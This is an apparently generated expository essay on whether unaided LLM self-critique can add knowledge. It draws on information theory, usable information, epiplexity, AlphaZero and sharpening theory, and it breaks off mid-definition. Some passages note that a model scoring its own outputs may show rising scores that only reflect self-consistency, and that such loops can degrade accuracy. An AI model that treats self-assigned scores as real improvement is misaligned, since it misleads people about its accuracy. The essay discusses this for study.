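# Whether unaided self-critique can add knowledge or only elicit what a model already has

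## What it means for a model to state, recognise or derive an answer

In self-critique, a large language model answers a question, is told to look for faults in its answer, and then either keeps the answer or writes another. The aim is to get a better answer without anyone supplying corrections. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model would not give the correct answer in the first place if it can correct itself. The model may have had the right answer all along, and the critique only brought it out. Or the critique may have produced an answer that did not exist before. Which explanation is right depends on the task and on what it means for a model to "have" an answer.

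Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is written $P(a \mid q)$. If the model writes out its working first, $P(a \mid q)$ is a sum over all the workings that end in $a$. Nobody can calculate that sum directly, so researchers estimate it by having the model answer the same question many times and counting how often it gives $a$. At the temperature zero setting, the software takes the most probable next token at every step, so in principle each run gives the same text.

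The same model can also judge an answer. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, distinguish a generator query, such as "what is 7+8?", from a validator query, such as "7+8=15, True or False?". The model samples both replies from its own probabilities, with no separate faculty for judging. Only the prompt differs, and the two replies need not agree.

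### One loop on one question

In a self-critique loop, a model produces an answer, judges it, and then revises it or picks among several answers. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Heather is buying razors that come in packs of four at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. The task is to find the cost of each razor if she takes two packs. Google's PaLM-2-L calculated the total for eight razors as 2 × $4 − $2 = $6, or 75 cents each. Luo and colleagues then gave the same model that answer to criticise. Its critique counted the second pack as free, which brought the total to $2, or 25 cents a razor, and marked the first answer as incorrect.

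In the revising form of the loop, the critique goes back to the model. Huang and colleagues prompt the model for an answer, then for a review of that answer, and then ask the original question again with the review attached. The final answer comes from $P(a' \mid q, a, c)$, where $a$ is the first answer and $c$ is the critique. This distribution can be very different from $P(a \mid q)$. For example, once the context includes "the second pack is free", 25 cents is a likely answer.

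The choosing form starts from many answers. Over repeated samples of the razor question, the right answer came up 0.93 times as often as the most common wrong one. Suppose 28 of 64 samples were 75 cents and 26 were the correct 25 cents (invented counts that fit the ratio). A majority vote returns 75 cents. If the model then judges each sample and rejects three more of the 75s than of the 25s, the vote returns 25 cents. Luo and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind on arithmetic problems and report that it reduced errors by an average of 9.55% compared with a plain vote.

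In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, simply taking the most common of nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K to 88.2%, from 76.7% with single answers. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reserve the term "self-correction" for revising an answer, because choosing among answers doesn't refine them and requires the right one to appear reasonably often among the samples. Revising can also produce an answer that is not among the samples, which choosing cannot do. But both methods rely on the model's own judgement, and the doubt about whether the model gains any new knowledge applies to both.

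### What "unaided" rules out

A self-critique loop is unaided if it uses only the model, the question and a fixed prompt, with no labels, tools, retrieved text, other models or human feedback. Huang and colleagues call this setting "intrinsic" self-correction. Three borderline cases have caused a fair amount of confusion.

One form of aid is a signal that only stops the loop. In some early experiments, researchers compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the two matched, without showing the model the key. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K with and without this signal, allowing at most two rounds of revision. With it, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. For a model that is right 75.9% of the time, this yes-or-no signal carries at most about 0.8 bits per question on the first answer.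 But it prevents the model from changing right answers, and it means that any answer still open to revision is wrong. On a question with four options, someone who guesses at random and never repeats a guess will be right 25% of the time with one try, but 75% of the time with three tries and a stop signal. A stop signal therefore counts as substantial aid. Runs that use it can still provide an upper bound on unaided self-correction. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, uses them this way, on the reasoning that a model that cannot repair its answers with the key's help will not be able to do so without it.

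A code interpreter, which runs programs and returns their output, is harder to classify. If the model writes its working as a short program and gets back the result, that result follows from the program and the rules of the programming language. The model may well have both already, so the interpreter adds no new fact about the world, but it does supply a finished calculation without the slips the model might have made by itself. A unit test, however, pairs an input with the output that a correct program must give. Somebody who knew that output put it in the test, so running the test gives the model something close to a label.

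Kamoi and colleagues class correction with an interpreter as "not intrinsic but fair". It is fair because there is no easy way to use the interpreter on the first answer, so the comparison between first and last answers is honest. They call it unfair to bring in a search engine only for the revision, since the model could have searched before answering at all. Fairness concerns the comparison and unaidedness concerns the inputs, and by the second standard both tools are aid. (An interpreter would have been no help to Heather, incidentally. It would have confirmed that (2 × 4 − 2) / 8 is 0.75. The mistake lay in reading the offer.)

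People argue most about the case where a model critiques itself using a written list of principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used such a list to train a model to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round of critique and revision. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When asked to find anything harmful or illegal in that reply, the model writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Its revision advises the user not to do it.

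The model evidently had the facts about privacy and law before anyone showed it a principle. The principle added the goal of using those facts to decide the answer. Bai and colleagues remark on the "small number of bits of information" in their principles and think those bits deserve careful study. Two of their results suggest that the instruction contributed more than the critique. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, and for the larger models, skipping the written critique and asking directly for a revision made little difference. Kamoi and colleagues add that the model had not been told to be harmless when it wrote its first answers. The gain from first answer to last therefore mixes the effect of self-critique with the effect of telling the model what the developers wanted.

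Huang and colleagues show how large that second effect can be on a task of writing text that contains a given list of words. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

Principles therefore count as part of a fixed prompt only if the model also has them when it writes its first answer. A text that stays the same for every question cannot reveal which answer to a particular question is right. "Check whether you have used every condition in the problem" contains no information about razors, but it can still change how the model uses what it already has. The same goes for worked examples in a prompt, which Luo and colleagues used to get their critiques.

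### Three senses of "already has"

In the narrowest sense, a model has an answer if it states it when asked. ChatGPT had the answer to 7+8 in this sense in September 2023, because it replied 15.

A wider sense includes answers that a model recognises, meaning that it scores them above the alternatives when shown them. One of the test questions that Li and colleagues used asks for Bruce Willis's real first name, and the validator query offers John and Walter. A model that answers John without being shown options, but picks Walter from the pair, recognises the answer without stating it. The name can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model that picks it reliably must have retained something from training. Self-critique loops can use this ability to recognise answers. Kamoi and colleagues cite the task of naming politicians born in New York, where a model can check each person on its list separately.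 They count it among the few kinds of task on which unaided correction works, because each check is much easier than writing the list.

A model can fail to recognise an answer that it can state, even though recognising seems easier. ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7+8, but replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False?". To measure this inconsistency, Li and colleagues had models write a correct and an incorrect answer to each arithmetic question and then judge them. GPT-4's verdict matched the kind of answer it had been asked to write on 75.6% of the arithmetic items, where chance would give 50%. On factual questions, its consistency was 95.3%. Those models are old now, but *The Validation Gap* (2025), an analysis of models' inner workings, also describes models that compute arithmetic but fail to validate it. A self-critique loop that relies on such verdicts can discard correct answers.

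In the widest sense, what a model already has includes answers it can derive from what it knows with further computation. In the Game of 24, a player combines four whole numbers into 24 by ordinary arithmetic. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. A model that can do arithmetic has all the knowledge this solution requires, but it may have to try dozens of combinations before it finds one that works, though checking each takes only one line.

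Satisfiability (SAT) problems are a larger example of the same kind. The task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a whole logical formula is true. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible assignments, but checking one only requires reading through the formula. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a SAT test and let each revise its answers unaided. All five improved. Mistral Large, for instance, went from 35% to 65% correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%. Revision changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, which depend much more on specialist knowledge, the gains were smaller and were statistically significant for only two of the five models.

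We would expect that pattern if revision helps most where the answer can be derived and easily checked. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from criticism itself, because the revised answers used more computation and Stav and colleagues did not compare them with a vote over an equal number of fresh answers.

Whether self-critique can add knowledge depends on what it means for a model to have an answer. If a model has only the answers it states, self-critique can add something, as when PaLM-2-L changed its answer from 75 cents to 25. If a model has every answer it could derive, self-critique adds nothing, almost by definition, because any answer the loop works out from the model and the question was derivable from them. A lucky guess is a partial exception, but an unaided loop can't distinguish it from a derived answer. This sense is so broad that anyone who knows the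 rules of chess "has" the best move in every position. Real disagreement is possible over the middle sense, in which a model has the answers it can recognise, because a loop may or may not end on answers that the model did not rank highest beforehand.

Recognising an answer can be hard to tell apart from deriving one. PaLM-2-L, for example, gave its verdict on the razors after writing several sentences of new arithmetic, which could count as either. A fair test has to set in advance how much working the judge may write, and then keep to that limit.

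### Elicitation, and the claim under test

Elicitation means getting a model to state what it already recognises or can derive. The usual contrast is with teaching, which puts in something the model lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the contrast into a quantity for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples with known answers. An answer to which the model gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so surprising answers are expensive. Add up the costs as the model meets each of the $n$ training examples for the first time, then subtract what the finished model would pay on $n$ fresh examples:

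$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss per new example. The total is called the excess description length, and it estimates how much usable information the model gained from the examples.

Eliciting a capability can take very little information. *Bits That Count* reports that in many cases a few bits in a single example are enough to elicit a large fraction of a model's best performance, provided the model already had the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap under study. These experiments use outside labels, so they are not unaided, but they explain why a stop signal or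 a one-line principle deserves suspicion, since even that little outside help can produce a very large gain. Donoway and colleagues also point out that a latent capability can look exactly like an absent one if we compare only what models do when asked. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the right one or merely fails to state it.

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of language feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write that when errors come from gaps in a model's knowledge, feedback from inside the model cannot identify what is missing. This is a fairly modest version of the claim, since it covers missing facts but not unfinished calculations. The stronger claim under test is that an unaided self-critique loop can raise a model's accuracy only by moving probability toward answers that the model already recognises as correct, and can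 never supply a correct answer that the model did not recognise before.

Defenders of the view that self-critique can only elicit what a model already has can appeal to the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The Game of 24 is an obvious problem for this view, because the player starts without a solution and finds one without any outside information.

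## The argument that a closed loop gains no information, and the reply from limited computation

Training stores some of what a language model's training text contained in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. The weights don't change after training, so an unaided self-critique loop has only them and the prompt to work with. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) write that such a loop cannot create information the model lacks, and they cite the data-processing inequality as the reason any improvement looks puzzling.

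### From the world to the transcript

Take some fact about the world, $W$, that a question might concern. Let $M$ stand for the weights together with the prompt, and $T$ for the transcript, meaning everything the loop writes from the first answer to the last revision. The argument needs three premises:

1. The world affects the transcript only through the weights and the prompt.
2. The software that runs the model computes each new token from the weights, the text so far and some random numbers.
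3. The random numbers are independent of $W$. A model that has to name the capital of Australia doesn't draw luckier numbers because the capital is Canberra.

The argument also needs a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define the mutual information of two uncertain quantities as

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x \sum_y f(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{f(x,y)}{f_1(x)\,f_2(y)}$$

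where $f(x,y)$ is the probability that $X=x$ and $Y=y$ occur together, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities of each by itself. If the two are independent, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. The same quantity equals $H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, the average drop in uncertainty about $X$ for someone who learns $Y$. (The entropy $H$ is the average of $\log_2 1/p$ over the possible outcomes.) A yes-or-no fact with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, so nothing can carry more than one bit about it.

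Now suppose somebody replaces each value of $Y$ with a function of that value. If the function merely renames the values, the sum stays the same. If it gives two values the same name, the sum stays the same or falls. Mixing in random numbers that are independent of everything else adds zero. The transcript is a function of $M$ and such numbers, so

$$I(W;T) \le I(W;M)$$

This is the data-processing inequality applied to the loop. It holds for any number of rounds, because $T$ already includes all of them.

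The inequality concerns averages, so a loop may still gain information on a single question by chance. Grünwald and Vitányi give a version for individual texts, which they credit to the mathematician Leonid Levin. In this version, the information in a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The chance that random processing adds $d$ bits about some other text is at most a constant times $2^{-d}$. For 20 bits, $2^{-d}$ is about one in a million.

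Even a small outside influence makes the first premise false. For example, a stop signal from an answer key opens a second path from the world to the transcript. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a formula for how such influences add up over repeated training. Each new model is a mixture of the previous one and an outside reference. If the reference has share $\alpha$, the step multiplies the error by $1-\alpha$, so the error never shrinks if every share is zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1% of its original size after 99 steps, even though the outside share has also fallen to 1% by then.

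### A fact that the model half knows

A closed loop can make a model more accurate without adding information. Suppose a yes-or-no fact has even odds, and the weights hold a signal about it that is right 70% of the time. When the signal points to "yes", a well-calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the model samples its answer in proportion to that probability, it is right when the signal is right and the sample follows it (0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time) or when the signal is wrong and the sample departs from it (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), for a total of 58%. If it always followed the signal, it would be right 70% of the time.

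So the model's answers are worse than its evidence. A loop can recover the difference by sampling repeatedly and taking a vote:

| Samples in the vote | How often the vote follows the signal | How often the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 66.0% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 69.3% |
| no limit | 100% | 70% |

The accuracy in each row is $0.3 + 0.4q$, where $q$ is how often the vote follows the signal. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed 70%, however many samples are taken. Critique and revision can't raise it above 70% either if this signal is their only information.

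The calculation in bits gives the same ceiling of 70%. A signal that is right 70% of the time carries 0.119 bits about the fact, and a single sampled answer carries only 0.019. An answer that is right a share $p$ of the time, for $p$ above one half, carries at least $1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. This bound is 0.119 at $p = 0.7$ and rises with $p$. If a loop were right 75% of the time, its transcript would carry at least 0.189 bits about the fact, which is more than the 0.119 bits in the weights.

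The inequality therefore doesn't prove that self-critique is useless, since in this example it allows a gain of twelve percentage points. But the model could get the same gain without any critique. At temperature zero it would give the answer it finds more probable and be right 70% of the time on the first attempt. If the model writes out its working first, though, temperature zero may not produce its most probable answer, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the answer with the highest total probability.

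The 70% ceiling also depends on the model having only one signal, but its weights may contain several pieces of evidence on the same question. If it had three independent signals, each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right 78.4% of the time. A model that used only one of them in its first answer could then exceed 70% by recalling the other two. The ceiling depends on everything in the weights that bears on the question, and nobody knows how to determine that for a real model.

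The inequality also doesn't guarantee that a loop will get anywhere near its ceiling. A signal that was always wrong would carry one full bit, so a loop that reversed every answer would go from 0% to 100%, but the loop has no way to detect that the answers need reversing. Using a signal can even do harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines Bayesian mutual information as the amount by which a signal lowers an agent's average surprise at real outcomes when the agent predicts from its own beliefs, right or wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the agent believes that two unrelated quantities tend to match. If both are fair coins, it expects a match two times out of three. Its average surprise at the second coin is 1 bit if it ignores the first coin and 1.085 bits if it doesn't, so it gains −0.085 bits of information. A model that is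 wrong about what errors look like could similarly lose accuracy by criticising itself.

### The factors of 8,051

8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Someone who doesn't know this can find out by dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and will succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. That person has learned something without getting any information from outside.

The inequality doesn't limit a model's accuracy here. The factors of 8,051 are fixed, so there is no uncertainty about them in Shannon's sense, and both sides of the inequality are zero. We can introduce some uncertainty by drawing two different primes at random from the ten between 50 and 100. There are 45 possible pairs, so the uncertainty is $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits. But no two pairs have the same product, so the product carries all 5.5 bits, and a question that gives the product determines the answer. A model that fails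 every such question could learn to get all of them right by some better procedure without violating the inequality.

The reason is that mutual information doesn't account for the work needed to use the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) write in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that the standard definition "unrealistically assumes agents are computationally unbounded". An unbounded agent has every factor of a number as soon as it has the number, while a real one has to do the 23 divisions first. Huang, Block and colleagues describe a similar idea as the dominant hypothesis about self-improvement. On this hypothesis, the loop extracts knowledge that is in the model but hard to access, so the gain is computational rather than statistical.

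### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu and colleagues replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on the observer. They start with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer may use. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise that any method in the set can achieve when it predicts $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $X$. The usable information is the difference:

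$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The set must allow the observer to ignore $X$, so that usable information is never negative. If the set contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

With the 45 pairs of primes, suppose an observer can read two factors when they are written out but can use only the last digit of an unfactored number. The last digit of 8,051 is 1, which leaves ten of the 45 pairs possible. Averaged over all the pairs, the last digit gives this observer about 2.0 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify the pair. If someone else does the division and writes "83 × 97", the observer gets all 5.5 bits. The division adds 3.5 bits of usable information without adding any mutual information.

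Xu and colleagues make the point with encrypted messages. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but recovering it without the private key takes more computation than anyone has. An observer with unlimited computation gets as much information from the encrypted text as from the original. Someone who reads ordinary language can learn almost nothing from the encrypted text until it is decrypted, so decryption creates usable information. The amount of usable information also depends on the direction of a calculation. Multiplying two large primes is easy but factoring their product is hard, so an observer with limited computation can work out the product from the primes but learns little about the primes from the product.

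Xu and colleagues prove that if $X$ is independent of $Y$, the usable information from $X$ to $Y$ is zero, whatever methods the observer has. Anything computed from $X$ is then also independent of $Y$. So even under the definition that advocates of usable information prefer, computation, including self-critique, can make existing evidence about $Y$ usable but can't create evidence when $X$ contains none.

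### What computation has been shown to create

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that the definition of usable information restricts how a predictor works but ignores the effort of finding it. A lookup table of factors, for instance, is quick to use but very slow to compile. They want one limit to cover both finding a predictor and using it, and they want to separate the part of the data that an observer can learn from the part that looks random to it. They also note that Xu and colleagues never explicitly proved that usable information can violate the inequality.

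Their definition uses a two-part code. Of all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit $T$, the code uses the one that minimizes the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, $S_T$, and the average number of encoding bits is its time-bounded entropy, $H_T$. A string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, since the best program just assigns every string the same probability, and its time-bounded entropy equals its length. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either. Prose has plenty of epiplexity, because a program that predicts it well has to contain a good deal of information about grammar and subject matter.

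Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic calculation can raise time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator $G$ stretches $k$ random bits into $n$ bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from true randomness, except with some tiny advantage $\varepsilon$. For observers limited to polynomial time,

$$H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) - H_{\text{Poly}}(U_k) > n - k - n\varepsilon - c$$

where $U_k$ stands for the $k$ random bits and $c$ is a fixed constant. If a generator stretches 256 bits into a million, Shannon's entropy stays at 256 bits at most, but the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly a million. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe and nobody has proved.

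This gives little support to the idea that self-critique adds knowledge, because the generator produces unpredictability, which most people would call noise. Finzi and colleagues show in a companion theorem that the epiplexity of the generator's output stays close to constant. The paper's result on structure is weaker. It proves, assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The proof gives no example of such data, and Finzi and colleagues call the amount very modest.

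The evidence that computation creates structure comes from experiments on cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step, with each cell's next value depending on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 gives periodic patterns, which the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise, and the models made no progress on it. Rule 54 gives complicated but partly regular patterns, on which the models kept improving as they trained, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only Rule 54 gave the models much structure to learn.

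The structure an observer learns also depends on its computing power. Another experiment with rule 54 compared models that could write out the intermediate rows with models that had to jump straight to the last one. With little computing power, the models that jumped did better, apparently by learning how recurring shapes move and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the models that wrote out every row did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly because they needed to learn only the short rule, not the shapes.

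These experiments support the claim that a model can learn a great deal from the consequences of a simple rule. They don't show that a model can do this by criticising itself, because in every case a program computed the correct final rows and the models trained on them. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure there is, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task.

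### AlphaZero and its referee

The best-known case of knowledge from computation is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started from the rules and saw no human games, yet became stronger than any human player. Both the rules and the learning algorithm are short. Finzi and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading of information theory, the megabytes in the trained network contain hardly any information beyond that short description, and they consider it absurd to conclude that AlphaZero learned next to nothing. They reply that, for anyone who can't do the computation in their head, having a description of the algorithm is different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

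That seems right, and it makes AlphaZero a good counterexample to the view that a closed system can never learn anything new. It is a less convincing analogy for self-critique. The rules of chess settle who won a finished game, and a few lines of code can apply them without error, so AlphaZero received a correct verdict on every game it finished, however poorly it judged positions at the time. An unaided critic has no such check and must rely on the model's own opinion, which can be wrong even on simple arithmetic, as ChatGPT's was on 7+8.

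The program that scores AlphaZero's games provides no information about the world outside the game. Like a code interpreter, it only supplies the results of calculations, but AlphaZero's learning depends on those results. If the program had regularly scored one kind of endgame wrongly, AlphaZero would have learned to steer toward that endgame.

### Whether deduction informs

Philosophers call a version of this problem logical omniscience. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation compatible with what the person knows. If some premises are true in all those situations, so is everything that follows from them. By this definition, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows every theorem that follows from them, and anyone who can read "8,051" knows its factors. But no human knows all the consequences of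 what they know. Shannon's measure has the same feature because it sets no limit on the agent's computation.

Hintikka went on to ask whether deduction gives us information at all. If a valid conclusion contains nothing that wasn't in its premises, it is hard to say what a mathematician gains by proving it. He called the lack of a good answer "the scandal of deduction". In *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973), he answered by distinguishing depth information from surface information. Depth information is what a statement rules out once someone has found every hidden contradiction among the possibilities. Surface information is what a given amount of logical work has shown the statement to rule out. Valid deduction can increase surface information but never depth information. No general mechanical method can compute depth information, so a reasoner has to rely on surface information.

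Mutual information resembles depth information in this respect, and usable information resembles surface information. This suggests that much of the disagreement over self-critique is about which quantity to call "knowledge". People who agree on every fact about the Game of 24 can still disagree about whether the player gained knowledge by finding the solution, because finding it adds surface information but no depth information.

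### Defences of the inequality

People who defend the inequality don't generally deny that factoring a number teaches something. Zenil and colleagues accept that different search procedures can make different parts of the same information accessible to a reasoner with limited computation. They regard the inequality as a limit on the total information available, which more computation helps a model approach but doesn't raise.

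Pimentel and Cotterell reach nearly the same conclusion using Bayesian mutual information, a measure built to avoid the odd results of Shannon's. They prove that processing can increase Bayesian mutual information, so the data processing inequality fails for it. But they also prove that the information an agent extracts can't exceed the true Shannon mutual information if the agent's belief when it sees no input is at least as close to the truth as the average of its beliefs over all the inputs it might see. Under some further conditions, including that the agent's beliefs don't rule out the truth, the extracted information reaches that limit with enough data.

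A different objection is that the counterexamples rely on outside information. In a blog post, Nottingham, who mentions having no training in the field, argues that this information enters through the choice of processing function. Pimentel and Cotterell give an example in which the processing subtracts the true mean from each data point. The agent doesn't know the true mean, so whoever chose the function supplied it. Nottingham makes a similar argument about decryption. A brute-force search yields many strings of gibberish and one message, and only someone who knows the language can pick out the message.

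The objection works against the example with the mean. It is weaker against RSA, where a searcher with unlimited computation can factor the public key, check the factors by multiplying them, and derive the private key without knowing the language. The searcher does need to know how RSA works, but one short, fixed description serves for every message. A theorem from Grünwald and Vitányi covers this case. When a program turns one text into another, the information about a third text can grow by at most the length of the program plus a constant. A short program that runs for a very long time can therefore add only a few bits in Shannon's or Levin's sense, although it may do a great deal of useful work.

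Nottingham's objection is easy to answer for unaided self-critique. The processing function is the model itself, and its weights are already part of $M$. Only the fixed prompt could add information. At eight bits per character, a 300-character prompt holds at most 2,400 bits, and these are the same for every question.

Zenil and colleagues have another worry, which I find — no theorem is needed to see its force — harder to answer.

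If one model proposes the answers, sets the target and gives the verdicts, a rising score may only mean that its outputs have become more consistent with each other. They write that movement away from the starting point has "no automatic interpretation as improvement".

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, provide a way to watch such movement. They studied loops in which a model writes questions, answers them, and trains on the results. After each round they fit a small language model to that round's text, and then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. If the fit is exact, the difference equals

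$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of text in round $t$ and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution lies from the old one. They call this the learnable information gain. In a 15-round run with a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a set of competition mathematics problems, the gain fell to zero at round 3. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and started to decline at round 9.

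That fits the idea that a loop uses up what it can reach and then does damage. But the formula doesn't measure truth. New gibberish would score well too, since the small model couldn't predict it either. A closed loop can therefore keep producing text that counts as new by this measure, and only a comparison with correct answers shows whether that text is any better.

### Contingent facts and consequences

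The two sides are mostly right about different questions. A contingent fact is one that could have been otherwise, such as Bruce Willis's real first name. If training left no trace of such a fact in the weights and the prompt doesn't reveal it, no amount of computation will recover it. The reply from limited computation doesn't change this, because usable information, like mutual information, is zero for independent quantities. Tayal and colleagues have this case in mind when they warn about gaps in a model's knowledge.

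The inequality sets no useful limit on deriving consequences. When the question determines the answer, as in factoring 8,051 or the Game of 24, the inequality allows 100% accuracy from the start. A model is limited by how much computation the search takes and how well it checks its answers.

One experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how both missing information and limited computation can hold a model back. They took random rows of 32 cells, ran rule 30 for four steps, and trained a language model to predict the result from the starting row with its first $h$ cells hidden. The model's average loss fell to $h$ bits and stopped there. The hidden cells were random, so the model could not infer them from the cells it saw, and more training would not have lowered the loss further. The inequality explains this minimum loss but not the computation needed to reach it, which grew exponentially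 with $h$, as one would expect of a model that has to keep track of all $2^h$ possible starting rows.

The answer to many ordinary questions is both a contingent fact and a consequence of other facts the model already has. Suppose a model's weights hold the birth years of two minor composers, but no text it trained on ever compared them. Asked directly which composer was older, the model might guess. A loop that makes it write down both years and check its answer against them can correct a wrong guess. The transcript then contains no more information about the composers than the weights did, but the model may not have picked the right answer beforehand, even when given only the two names to choose from.

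The inequality limits a loop to what follows from the weights and the prompt, which includes much more than the answers the model already recognises. The stronger claim, that a loop can only move probability toward those answers, also requires that the model's critic can't reliably judge any answer the model would not have recognised without the extra work. No theorem about information settles whether that is true, because it depends on how well models check answers. It looks false for factoring, where one multiplication is enough to check an answer. It is more plausible for a long proof, where the critic has to judge dozens of steps and may accept a bad one for the same reason that the model wrote it.

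## Sharpening: moving probability toward the answers a model scores highest

If a model is better at judging responses than at writing them, it can improve by using its own judgement to choose among them. Huang, Block and colleagues build a mathematical theory on this idea. They start with a base model, the model before the loop starts, which gives a score to every possible response. They define self-improvement as moving the model's probability toward the highest-scoring responses, and call this sharpening. The theory is the most exact version of the view that a loop can only bring out what the model already recognises. It also shows how many samples sharpening takes.

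### Self-reward and the sharpened model

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A response here is the whole text, including any working, and the answer is only its last part. A self-reward is any score for a response computed from the model alone. The theorems use the simplest one, the log-probability of the response:

$$r(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

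Other self-rewards include the response's log-probability divided by its length, the share of samples that reach the same final answer, and the grade the model gives when prompted to mark the response.

Let $y^*(x)$ be the response with the highest self-reward. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the prompts come from, a model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened when

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

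For example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model gives the top response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. The definition doesn't require the top response to be correct, so a perfectly sharpened model could get every question wrong.

Finding $y^*$ is hard, so the base model doesn't already give it every time. Anyone with the model can quickly calculate the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast. Taking the most probable token at each step can miss it, but Huang and colleagues prove that this always works once the top response has a probability above one half. Each token in that response must then have a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so it is the most probable token at that step. A loop therefore only has to bring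 $\delta$ below one half. Sampling at temperature zero, which takes the most probable token at each step, will then give $y^*$.

### What it costs to find the top response

In what Huang and colleagues call the sample-and-evaluate framework, the algorithm draws $n$ prompts, samples $N$ responses to each from the base model, and gets the probability of each response. It has no other access to the base model. They measure its efficiency by the total number of samples, $m = nN$.

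An algorithm that only chooses among samples has to draw the top response before it can choose it. If that response has a probability of 5%, the chance of missing it in $N$ draws is $0.95^N$, so it takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a probability of 1%, it takes 299. The number of draws grows roughly in proportion to one over the probability, and the average of that quantity over prompts is the coverage coefficient:

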